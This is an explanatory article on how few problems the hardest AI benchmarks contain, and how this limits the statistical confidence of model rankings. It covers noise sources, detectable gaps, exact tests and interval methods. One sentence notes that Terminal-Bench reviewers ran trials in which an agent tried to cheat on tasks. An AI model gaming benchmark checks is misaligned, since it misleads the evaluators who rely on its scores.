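# Statistical power of small benchmarks used to rank frontier AI models

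## How a few dozen problems become a ranking

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. Developers and outside evaluators give the same set to many AI models, score each model as a percentage, and rank the models by score. Frontier models are the most capable models of the day, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and some of the hardest benchmarks used to rank them have fewer than a hundred problems. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. With so few problems, power is often low, and the top model may rank first because of one or two problems it could easily have missed.

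Evaluators test AI models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026) combines that year's two 15-problem papers into a set of 30. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research group Epoch AI, consists of research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems, two of them public, and Epoch normally reports scores on the 41 private ones. Terminal-Bench gives tasks in a computer terminal to agents, which are models that run commands and work through many steps on their own. The Terminal-Bench team cut the set from 74 tasks for version 4.0 in August 2026, and the new total is 66 according to *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a page from Snorkel AI, one of the project's sponsors. Two newer tests are about the same size: Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which consists of unsolved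 conjectures, and Terminal-Bench-Science, which consists of scientific computing tasks.

| Test | What one problem asks for | Problems | Weight of one problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | A whole number from 0 to 999 | 30 | 3.3 points |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | A computed answer to a research-level question | 43 (41 private) | 2.4 points on the private set |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | A finished job that passes automatic checks | 66 | 1.5 points |
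| FrontierMath Erdős | A formal proof or disproof of an open conjecture | 68 | 1.5 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | A finished scientific workflow | 70 | 1.4 points |

These are not obscure tests. In the launch announcement OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, three of the five appear among the headline results.

### Why hard tests are small

Easy questions take little effort to write in bulk, but the top models now answer nearly all of them correctly, so the results no longer separate those models. Evaluators call this saturation. Vals AI's *AIME* shows it in the final standings from April 2026, where the top three models scored 98.13%, 96.88% and 96.88%. The company then stopped running the test on new releases. Tier 4 reached the same point within months, when OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra, equivalent to one wrong answer on 41 or 43 problems.

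Harder problems spread the models out again. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were 4.9 points apart on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 12.7 points apart on the harder version 3.0. A wider gap is easier to detect, but making the problems harder leaves evaluators with fewer of them.

Writing the problems is part of what makes a benchmark expensive. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so few people can write one. Humanity's Last Exam, a much larger expert test, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributions, according to *MathArena* (2025). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives an example from law, a set of 510 labelled contracts with an estimated cost of about $2 million.

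Checking a benchmark's tasks and answers takes a long time. Each task in *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper on version 2.0, has its own software environment, a human-written solution, and a set of tests. For version 3.0, the team added reviews by domain experts and trial runs, including some in which an agent tried to cheat. More than 100 contributors and reviewers produced 74 tasks. Written proofs take even longer to check because somebody has to read them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a rival project, First Proof, which needed 30 referees for 39 submissions in its second round of ten problems. The organisers would have to repeat that work for every new model. Adamczewski and Bloom avoid it by accepting only proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step.

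A human baseline, the score that skilled people get on the same problems, costs even more. If a specialist needs a day for each problem, completing Tier 4 once takes 43 working days, and no single specialist covers number theory, algebraic geometry and category theory.

Running the models is also expensive. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows an agent eight hours per task, and a full evaluation of one model on Snorkel AI's leaderboard costs from about $100 to $9,600. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) sets a cap of $300 and 72 hours of working time per problem, and one run of GPT-6 Astra cost roughly $20,000. The extreme case is the "Challenges" from Terminal-Bench (2026), each of which is a benchmark with a single task that would take a team of experts months. One attempt lasts days and costs $1,000 or more.

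### From answer to rank

A model can use up to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on each Tier 4 problem. It may reason at length and run Python code, but before reaching that limit it must submit a short program that returns the answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong or missing answer earns 0.

A model samples each token at random from a weighted list of candidates, so two attempts at the same problem can produce different results. A run is one attempt at every problem in the benchmark, and the share of problems solved in a run is the model's pass@1. Evaluators often average this share over several runs and call the average pass@1 too. MathArena gives each model four attempts per problem, the Terminal-Bench leaderboards use five, and FrontierMath Erdős, where attempts are expensive, allows one.

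Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* averages three attempts within each task and then averages across tasks, so that every task counts equally. An attempt scores zero if it runs out of time or if the model refuses it on safety grounds. In the overall index, Terminal-Bench counts for one third of the score, and a single Terminal-Bench task is worth half a point.

The last step is to sort the models by score, which discards the size of the gaps between them. On a 30-problem test with one attempt per problem, one more correct answer raises a model's score by 3.3 points. Averaging over several runs allows smaller differences in score but adds no problems. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 held first place with 83.4% and Fable 5 held second with 83.1%. Five attempts at each of 89 tasks make 445 attempts, so the two scores correspond to 371 and 370 successes, a difference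 of one attempt.

The top scores in the 4.0 table are nearly as close. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0* puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, first with 67.2%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Those percentages fit 133, 129 and 127 successes in 198 attempts, which would put first and third place six successes apart, equivalent to two tasks.

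### Two kinds of noise, and a coin

Run noise is the variation in a score that arises because the same model answers the same problem differently each time. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an account of tests on the first version of the benchmark, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs. They were not the same six: the runs had four problems in common and solved eight between them. (One run went through the web app and the other through Epoch's own software, so sampling may not account for all of the difference.)

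Problem-sampling noise is the variation in scores that comes from which problems of a given kind ended up in the test. It exists even for a model that never changes its answers. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) imagines two such models answering 100 true-or-false questions, where one gets 50 right and the other 52. Another 100 questions from the same source would typically move either total by about five, so a lead of two is very weak evidence that one model is better. Repeating the runs reduces only run noise, so reducing problem-sampling noise requires more problems.

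A fair coin flipped 30 times, once for each AIME problem, with heads standing for a solved problem, will land heads 15 times on average, but anything from 10 to 20 is ordinary. Someone who saw 15 heads and knew nothing else about the coin could give a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 67% for its true rate of heads. If the 30 flips were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true rate. Bowyer and colleagues note that people often misread this as a 95% chance that one particular interval contains it. The bars on a chart may show something other than a 95% interval. Epoch AI's bars for FrontierMath Erdős extend one standard error each way, so they are about half as wide as a 95% interval.

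If two fair coins are each flipped 30 times and ranked by heads, about half the time the leader is ahead by at least three heads, or 10 percentage points, even though the coins are identical. A gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if equal coins would produce one at least that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. With 30 flips each, that takes a gap of nine heads, or 30 points. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had access to and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back, a 30-point difference that was not statistically significant.

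Power concerns the opposite mistake, missing a difference that is there. If one of the coins is replaced with a loaded one that lands heads 60% of the time, the loaded coin is better by 10 points but will clear the nine-head bar in only about 8% of trials. That percentage is the test's power against a 10-point difference. The raw ranking is right more often, because the loaded coin finishes ahead about three times in four. But the fair coin finishes ahead nearly one time in five, and nobody can tell from a single result whether the better coin won.

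Unlike separate coins, the models are all tested on the same problems. Comparing two models problem by problem cancels some of the luck of which problems were easy, so a real benchmark can usually detect somewhat smaller gaps than you could detect between two coins.

### These problems, or problems like these

How much of this matters depends on what the ranking is for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two quantities that are usually reported as a single percentage. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the test questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance across the wider set of similar questions.

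Benchmark accuracy is a model's accuracy on the specific problems in a benchmark. For a given run, anyone can find which model solved more of them by counting, and run noise matters only when asking whether a rerun would give the same order. Generalized accuracy is a model's accuracy on problems of the same kind, so comparisons must also allow for problem-sampling noise, which widens the intervals. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, compares both quantities on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

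Sometimes people care about the fixed set itself. Wang's examples are a driving-theory test with published questions and a list of famous open problems. In Epoch AI's first round of FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures and four other models solved none. This is weak evidence of how the five models would compare on another 68. But a disproof that passes the Lean checker is valid regardless of the results on the other problems, and as a first success it needs no error bar. Wang accepts a sample of one in such cases, but says ordinary statistical standards apply again once the initial surprise is over.

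Most claims people make about rankings, such as "the best coding model" or "a lab that has caught up", concern work that isn't in the test, so they are claims about generalized accuracy. Leaderboards often print margins that apply only to accuracy on the test's own tasks. Snorkel AI's table gives Opus 5.5 a score of 64.8% ±3.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and the margin covers only run-to-run variation. That is reasonable for predicting how Opus 5.5 would score if it took the same 66 tasks again. Wang criticizes the earlier Terminal-Bench paper for the same practice, calling confidence intervals built from run noise alone incorrect because most readers want to know about the underlying ability. Wang seems right about the readers, since a company choosing a coding agent will use it on tasks other than those 66.

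It is also hard to say what wider class of problems these benchmarks represent, and no formula can solve this, because nobody drew the problems at random from a list. The Terminal-Bench team asked contributors for tasks "well beyond the current frontier of model ability". Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who picked the 68 Erdős conjectures out of 652 open ones, calls the choice personal and subjective. Seven of the 68 concern Sidon sets, and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that one new idea might conceivably settle all seven. In that case, the 68 problems would provide less independent information than their number suggests. An interval that treats such a set as a random sample describes an imagined pool of problems that the same people might equally well have chosen. The uncertainty is presumably larger for any broader claim.

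Splitting a small test by subject makes the scores less precise, because each one rests on fewer tasks. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks across five groups of sciences, an average of 14 each, and the Terminal-Bench team's announcement also compares models within each group. In the mathematical sciences, Fable 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 33.3% to 31.4%. In a group of average size, one task counts for about seven percentage points, more than the 1.9-point gap between the two models.

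## Theory and simulation: how large a lead a small test can detect

The random error in a model's score depends on the number of problems, how much the model's chance of success varies between them, and how many times it attempts each one. One formula relates these quantities, and another gives the smallest lead that a test of a given size can reliably detect.

### The error in one score

Let pᵢ be the chance that a model solves problem i on one attempt. Assume that the problems are a random sample from a large pool of similar problems and that attempts are independent.

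One attempt at problem i scores 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, so its variance (the average squared distance from its mean) is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This is zero when the model always succeeds or always fails, and largest, at 0.25, when its chance is even. Averaging K attempts divides this variance by K. The chances also differ from problem to problem, and drawing problems at random adds their variance, Var(pᵢ), which stays the same however often the model tries. Averaging over N problems divides the total by N:

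variance of the score = (1/N) × [ Var(pᵢ) + E(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / K ]

E means the average over the pool. The first term in the brackets is problem-sampling noise and the second is run noise. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the score and the model's true accuracy on problems of this kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied this textbook decomposition to tests of language models.

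A test might draw 30 problems from a pool in which a model always solves a third, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time. The model's true accuracy is 50%. For two thirds of the problems, the chance of success pᵢ differs from that average by 0.5, so Var(pᵢ) is 0.167. Only the remaining third adds run noise, whose variance averages 0.083 over the pool. With one run per problem, the two terms add up to 0.25 and the standard error is 9.1 points. Five runs reduce it to 7.8 points, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 7.5. Halving the original 9.1 points would therefore take more problems instead of more runs, 120 of them with one run each.

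With a single run, the two variance terms always add up to the average accuracy times one minus the average accuracy. A score of 15 out of 30 has the same standard error whether the model always gets the same result on each problem or has a 50% chance on every problem. Repeating the run leaves the first model's standard error unchanged but shrinks the second's toward zero. Miller works out an intermediate case, where the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Averaging two attempts per problem removes a third of the variance, averaging four removes half, and no number of attempts can remove more than two thirds.

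Repeated runs can also lead to error bars that are too short. In the 30-problem example, five runs produce 150 attempts, and treating these as 150 independent problems gives a standard error of 4.1 points instead of 7.8. Counting only run noise, as the margin on Snorkel AI's Terminal-Bench table does, would give a standard error of 2.4 points.

Another shortcut is to lower the model's temperature, the setting that controls how often it picks a less likely token, but this can backfire. At zero the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the score looks stable. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions, the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and setting the temperature to zero pushes each one to 0 or 1. This removes run noise but triples the variance from problem sampling, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is 1/4 either way, but at the original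 temperature evaluators could have averaged away two thirds of it by repeating the runs.

The formula also assumes that the problems are independent, which is doubtful for the seven conjectures on Sidon sets in FrontierMath Erdős. If a model always solved either all seven or none, and the other 61 problems were independent, the standard error would be 27% larger, and the set of 68 would give only as much precision as about 42 independent problems. Miller recommends correcting the standard error for such clusters. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error for Anthropic's models was about three times the uncorrected one.

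### The smallest detectable gap

Two models tested on the same N problems can be compared by subtracting one model's result from the other's on each problem. If each model makes one attempt per problem, each difference is 1, 0 or −1. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is σ_D/√N, where σ_D is the standard deviation of these differences. The gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

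A true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors is not enough for good power, because the observed gap would fall short of the bar half the time. To clear it 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Adding the two numbers gives

minimum detectable gap = 2.80 × σ_D / √N

σ_D depends on how similarly the two models do on the same problems. Its square is the sum of the variances of the two models' results, minus twice their covariance. For models with accuracies near 50%, each variance is 0.25. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 0.125 and σ_D is 0.5. If the models take different problems, the covariance is zero and σ_D rises to 0.71.

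| Problems | Minimum detectable gap, same problems | The same gap in problems | Minimum detectable gap, different problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26 points | 8 | 36 points |
| 41 | 22 points | 9 | 31 points |
| 66 | 17 points | 11 | 24 points |
| 300 | 8 points | 24 | 11 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 44 | 6 points |

These figures are for one run per model, and those for 30 or 41 problems are rough because the formula assumes the gap follows a bell curve. The assumed correlation of 0.5 is reasonable. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that the variance of the difference is usually close to the variance of one model's results. If the two are equal, σ_D is 0.5 at 50% accuracy.

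The detectable gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of problems, so halving it takes four times as many problems. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, and first and third place in its table are about three points apart. Detecting a true gap of that size with one run per model would take around 2,200 tasks.

Comparing models on the same problems helps because some problems are hard for every model. If a test happens to contain an unusually hard batch, both scores drop and the gap between them hardly changes. Run noise doesn't cancel, because one model's luck on an attempt is independent of the other's. Pairing therefore removes much of the problem-sampling noise but none of the run noise. Run noise then makes up a larger share of what is left, so repeated runs help more in a paired comparison than they do for a single score.

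In the 30-problem example, suppose two models have the same chance as each other of solving each problem. If they took different sets of 30, the standard error of the gap would be 12.9 points with one run and 11.1 with five. If they took the same 30, it would be 7.5 points with one run and 3.3 with five. This is the extreme case, in which using the same problems removes all the problem-sampling noise. Real models differ in which problems they tend to fail, so some of this noise always remains.

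Wang works through HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for typical pairs of models with accuracies around 50%. Without pairing or averaging, a gap has to reach 11 points to be significant. Pairing alone lowers the bar to 8 points, and so does averaging alone. Using both brings it down to between 2 and 4. (These are bars for significance. The gaps that a test would detect with 80% power are about 1.4 times as large.)

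On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that the standard error from run noise in paired comparisons was typically more than twice that from problem sampling. If the ratio were two on a 66-task test, making three attempts per task instead of one would lower the minimum detectable gap from 17 points to about 12, and five attempts would lower it to about 10. Even with unlimited attempts, it would stay near 8. The top three on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which uses three attempts per task, are much closer together than that.

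Repeated runs alone can establish a small lead in one situation, when one model is better by the same amount on every question. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions, on each of which one model has a 60% chance of answering correctly and the other 61%. With one attempt per question, the standard error of the gap is about seven points, far too large to detect a one-point difference. Enough attempts would make the difference certain, because the choice of questions has no effect on the gap. The lead may still have no practical value, since both models would score 100% if each answered every question many times and submitted its most common answer.

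### How many problems a test needs

Benchmark designers can solve the same formula for the number of problems they need, which is (2.80 × σ_D / gap)². Miller uses it to suggest that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a three-point difference requires 969.

Miller's example mistakenly uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference. Its stated assumptions, evenly spread scores with a correlation of 0.5, give 1/12, which lowers the answer to about 730 questions. The example also assumes no run noise. If each model made a single attempt per question, the test would need roughly 3,600 questions under the same assumptions about scores. For gaps of three points, 1,000 questions is therefore a sensible round number when each model makes many attempts per question, but too few when it makes only one.

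*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) builds a reporting method on this calculation. For any two models on a leaderboard, the method divides the number of problems in the test by the number needed to detect the observed gap with 80% power. A ratio of 1 or more means the test is large enough for a gap of that size. A gap that only just reaches significance has a ratio of about one half, because 1.96 squared is about half of 2.80 squared. A lead can therefore be significant on a test with about half the problems needed for 80% power.

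(Kotawala warns against a misreading here. The ratio describes the size of the benchmark, and plugging an observed gap into a power formula says nothing new about whether that particular lead is real. The p-value already contains the same information.)

The number of problems a test needs is easy to miscalculate by a factor of two, as Kotawala illustrates with five tools and formulas. Telling a model with 65% accuracy from one with 60% takes 1,028 shared problems when their results have a correlation of 0.3. Kotawala reports that Jacob Cohen's standard textbook formula, the program G*Power and the "pwr" package for R give 736. To allow for pairing, a user might multiply that by one minus the correlation, which would give 515.

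The figure of 736 includes the variance of only one model's results, but the difference between two models has roughly twice that variance before any allowance for correlation. If the models took separate tests, each would need about 1,470 problems. Another tool, statsmodels, returns that larger figure, and the same multiplication then gives 1,030. Someone who followed the shortcut would build a test half as large as it should be, though Kotawala doesn't claim to have found this mistake in published work.

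### Counting the problems where two models differ

With 30 or 40 problems, it is safer to calculate exact probabilities than to approximate them with a bell curve. The usual method for comparing two models with one run each is McNemar's test (1947), which uses only the discordant problems, those that one model solved and the other missed. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that solved a given discordant problem, as in a fair coin flip.

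Suppose two models take the 41 private problems of FrontierMath Tier 4. The first solves seven problems that the second misses, and the second solves two that the first misses, so the first leads by five problems, or 12 percentage points. If each model were equally likely to win each of these nine discordant problems, a split at least as uneven as seven to two, in either direction, would occur with probability 92/512. This p-value of 0.18 means the lead is not significant. If the first model instead solved six problems that the second missed, and the second solved none that the first missed, the lead would be only one problem larger, but it would be significant, with a p-value of 2/64, or 0.03.

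The same 12-point lead can also come from a split of five to nothing (p = 0.06) or twelve to seven (p = 0.36). Readers can't distinguish these cases using only the two overall scores, so they can't run the test if a leaderboard publishes only percentages. This is a good reason to release results problem by problem, as both Wang and Kotawala recommend.

| Discordant problems | Least uneven split that is significant | Lead on a 41-problem test |
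|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | None | None |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 15 points |
| 9 | 8 to 1 | 17 points |
| 12 | 10 to 2 | 20 points |
| 15 | 12 to 3 | 22 points |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 24 points |

The first row of the table matters for saturated tests. If a model misses only five of 41 problems, another model that solves all 41 leads by five to nothing, which isn't significant. So once a model reaches 88%, no other model can beat it significantly in a single run. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, so another model could lead it by at most one problem. Leads can also be too small to be significant when models solve very few problems. On FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra's lead of two conjectures to none gives a p-value of 0.5.

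With six discordant problems, the exact test's p-value is 0.03 if one model solves all six and 0.22 if it solves five, with no possible value in between. As a result, the test raises false alarms less often than the permitted 5% and misses more real differences. Kotawala simulated comparisons on 500 problems, choosing true gaps that should be detected 80% of the time according to the formula. The exact test detected them 76% of the time in the median case, compared with 79% for the ordinary approximate version. The mid-p test, a compromise that counts only half the probability of the observed result, also reached 79%. It would give the seven-to-two split a p-value of 0.11.

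A 12-point lead with p = 0.18 is still some evidence that the leader is better. Bowyer and colleagues point out that Bayesian methods, which start with an assumption about what is likely and update it with the data, can give the probability that one model is better. That probability depends a good deal on the starting assumption. In a simple version for discordant problems, if every possible long-run split between the two models is assumed to be equally likely, a result of seven to two gives the first model about a 95% probability of being better. Someone who expected frontier models to be closely matched would start with more weight near an even split. If that prior belief were worth 18 earlier discordant problems divided nine to nine, the probability would be about 83%.

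### Why significant leads are too large

Low power also means that when a small test produces a statistically significant lead, the lead is usually bigger than the real difference.

On a 41-problem test with σ_D at 0.5, the standard error of a gap is 7.8 points, so a lead must exceed about 15 points to be significant. Suppose that one model is truly better by 10 points. Its measured lead will be significant only when luck adds five points or more, which happens about a quarter of the time. The average measured lead in those runs is about 20 points, twice the true difference.

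When the true lead is five points, about one test in ten gives a significant result. The average gap among those significant results is around 19 points, and roughly one in 20 of them has the weaker model in front. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, which discusses scientific studies in general, Gelman and Carlin (2014) called an exaggerated magnitude a Type M error and a wrong sign a Type S error.

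Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, brought power analysis to language-processing research, using a method that works for almost any test. They assume a true difference, simulate thousands of sets of results from it, run the significance test on each, and count how often it detects the difference. In their main example, two models agree on 90% of a benchmark's 500 items. The new model alone is right on 6% and the old one alone on 4%, a true gap of two points. McNemar's test detects this gap about 25% of the time, and the significant results exaggerate it by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 items, power rises to nearly 80% and the exaggeration falls to a factor of 1.1.

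Power and exaggeration both depend on the size of the true gap relative to the standard error, so a two-point gap on 500 items and a ten-point gap on 41 problems give almost the same result, with power near 25% and leads about twice their true size. A test with a few hundred problems still has low power and exaggerates leads if the models it ranks are very close.

Card and colleagues also show that the field has long done this. WNLI, a test in the popular GLUE collection, had 147 items, and its best model scored 94.5%. They estimated that a new model would have to score 5.3 points higher for the test to have 80% power, but a perfect score was only 5.5 points higher. The average improvement in papers that claimed a record on WNLI was 1.7 points.

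Any filter that favours large leads will tend to exaggerate them, even without a formal significance test. A developer who ran ten small benchmarks and advertised the three with the widest margins would, on average, advertise margins wider than the true ones.

### Error bars on a few dozen problems

Leaderboards more often show an error bar around each score than a statistical test for each pair of models. The bar is usually the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the score itself. This relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues tested how well this approximation holds with few results.

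They drew 100 true accuracies, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. For each accuracy they generated 200 simulated tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 tests in total. They repeated this five times with fresh random numbers. For every test they built several kinds of interval at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, then measured each kind's coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true accuracy. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage.

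The normal-theory intervals had too little coverage at every test size. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall grew on smaller tests. The popular bootstrap method, which redraws questions from the test thousands of times and records how much the score varies, also had too little coverage. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely both stayed close to the stated coverage at all four sizes. The Clopper–Pearson interval never has too little coverage, but it is wider than necessary.

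Much of the failure happens at the two ends of the scale. If a model solves every problem or none, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. So does the bootstrap, because every resample has the same score. If every true accuracy is equally likely, so is each of the 31 possible scores on a 30-problem test, and a score of 0 or 30 occurs 6% of the time. Normal-theory intervals have zero width in those cases and miss the true accuracy, which already exceeds the 5% of misses that a 95% interval allows. The share is 18% with 10 problems and 50% with 3.

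The normal interval is good enough for a model with a true accuracy of 50%, where its coverage on 30 problems is about 96%. It is least reliable for models at the top of a nearly saturated benchmark. At a true accuracy of 95%, coverage falls to about 78%, mainly because such a model gets all 30 right more than a fifth of the time.

Wilson's method avoids the problem by calculating a standard error for each possible true accuracy, rather than from the observed score. The 95% interval contains every accuracy for which the observed score lies within 1.96 of that accuracy's standard errors. This moves the interval's centre from the observed score to roughly the score the model would have if it had attempted four more problems and solved two of them.

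If a model solves 38 of 41 problems (92.7%), the normal interval runs from 84.7% to 100.7%, even though accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The Wilson interval runs from about 81% to 97%, and the Bayesian interval is almost identical. If the model solves all 41, the normal interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, while the Wilson interval extends down to 91%. The same errors appear in real data. When Bowyer and colleagues plotted many models' first attempts at one of the 15-problem AIME exams from 2025, some of the normal intervals had zero width and others ran past the end of the scale.

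They ran similar simulations comparing two models on the same questions, where the models' results were usually positively correlated. At small sizes, the Bayesian intervals for the gap again came closest to their nominal coverage, and all the others fell well short. But when the two true accuracies were set equal, the normal-theory interval for paired results did about as well as the Bayesian one. Equal accuracies are the case that matters for false claims of a lead, so the normal-theory interval may produce fewer such claims than its overall coverage suggests.

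The main simulations favoured the Bayesian intervals because they generated data under the same assumption the intervals make, that all accuracies are equally likely. When Bowyer and colleagues broke that assumption, for example by making nearly all the true accuracies high, the Bayesian intervals for a single score became too wide on small tests, though less so as the number of questions grew. Intervals that are too wide are a smaller problem than intervals that are too narrow, at least for someone deciding whether to believe a ranking. The Wilson interval needs no prior assumption and did about as well for single scores, so it is the simplest fix for a leaderboard with one error bar per model.

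### What later work changed in Miller's method

Miller's paper is the usual starting point for error bars on tests of language models. When common practice was to print the highest number in bold, Miller recommended printing a standard error next to every score, correcting for clusters, repeating attempts, comparing models question by question, and calculating power in advance. Most of the papers from 2025 and 2026 keep this framework and correct parts of it.

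Miller based the standard errors on the central limit theorem, on the condition that the test has a large number of questions, and considered the bootstrap unnecessary in ordinary cases. Bowyer and colleagues changed this advice for small tests, with simulations that mostly show how much Miller's condition matters. They warn against relying on the theorem below "a few hundred" questions and deliberately set no exact limit. Wang sets a lower threshold, accepting the theorem for paired comparisons above about 100 questions. Tests with 30 to 70 problems are too small by either standard.

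They also simulated small tests with related questions and found that Miller's intervals, even when corrected for clusters, contained the true value too rarely. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters reached the right coverage at every test size.

Miller had explained why repeated attempts and pairing should help, but not how much they help in practice. Wang added measurements, estimating both kinds of noise from millions of individual answers. Kotawala then used the formulas to audit two public leaderboards, but wrongly describes Miller's sample-size formula as one for unpaired comparisons. The formula subtracts the covariance between the two models, which makes the comparison paired. Kotawala's finding that paired tests need a median of 2.15 times fewer questions is therefore relative to the unpaired calculation, which Miller had already advised against using when both models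 answer the same questions.

Miller assumes throughout that a benchmark's questions represent a larger pool. Keller and colleagues distinguish a model's accuracy on that pool (generalized accuracy) from its accuracy on just the benchmark's questions (benchmark accuracy). The simple standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, because it includes question-sampling noise that doesn't apply when the questions are fixed. Keller and colleagues also propose a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty together with each AI model's ability. On GPQA-Diamond, this gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about how difficulties vary, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

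When another AI model marks the answers, a different judge or different wording in its instructions can produce different marks for the same answers, and Miller's formula leaves out this source of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones in applications on safety and political ideology. Adding questions doesn't help, because it narrows the interval without reducing the judge's bias. AIME, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench avoid this problem by checking answers automatically.

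Wang points out a drawback of automatic checking on very hard tests. An agent may work on a task for hours, but the evaluator learns only whether it passed or failed. Human examiners learn more from one hard problem because they look at how the candidate solved it. Wang argues that if benchmarks keep getting smaller and harder, they will probably have to provide more information per problem.

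## Repeated-run experiments: how much a model's score changes from run to run

Run noise depends on a model's chance of solving each problem, which can be estimated only by giving the model the same problems more than once. GPT-5 Pro got the same score in two runs on FrontierMath Tier 4, but of the eight problems it solved at least once, it solved four in only one of the runs. If each of those four had been equally likely to be solved in either run, the two scores would have had only a 3 in 8 chance of matching.

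By a rough estimate from these results, the standard deviation of a single run's score is about three percentage points, or 1.4 problems. The standard deviation is the typical distance between one run's score and the average over many runs. GPT-5 Pro's score was a record when Epoch AI published it, but it was only one problem ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which is less than the variation to expect from running GPT-5 Pro again. GPT-5 Pro solved one problem in both runs that no other model had solved, so that success is better supported.

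### Where the variation comes from

Run noise begins with the random choice of each token, which two settings, temperature and top-p, control. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token. Top-p removes unlikely tokens before the draw. At a top-p of 0.9, the software keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%.

The random draws start from a number called a seed, and evaluators usually change the seed for each run. Keeping the same seed can make a run repeatable, but the score still comes from one set of draws. Wang also points out that a fixed seed only works for exactly the same model.

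Two runs can differ even at temperature zero. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the server is processing together. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the output depends on that choice.

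An early difference between two runs of an agent can also change what the agent sees next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe two runs of the open model Qwen3-32B at temperature zero. The task was to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then worded the next step slightly differently. One run searched for the class in a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the file. The other searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

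Differences between runs usually appeared early. For DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1.0 and 56 at temperature zero. Nearly all of the agent's work came after these points.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect run noise to grow as tasks get longer, because small differences have more time to compound. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't vary task length. On a pass-or-fail task, run noise is also limited, reaching its maximum when the chance of success is 50%. If longer tasks push more chances of success toward 50%, a single run's total error at a given accuracy stays the same, but more of that error is run noise, which repeated runs can reduce.

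### Thirty problems and many runs

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small open models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, using the same settings in every run. The models had about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Scores varied most on the two smallest tests, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and AMC 2023 (40 problems).

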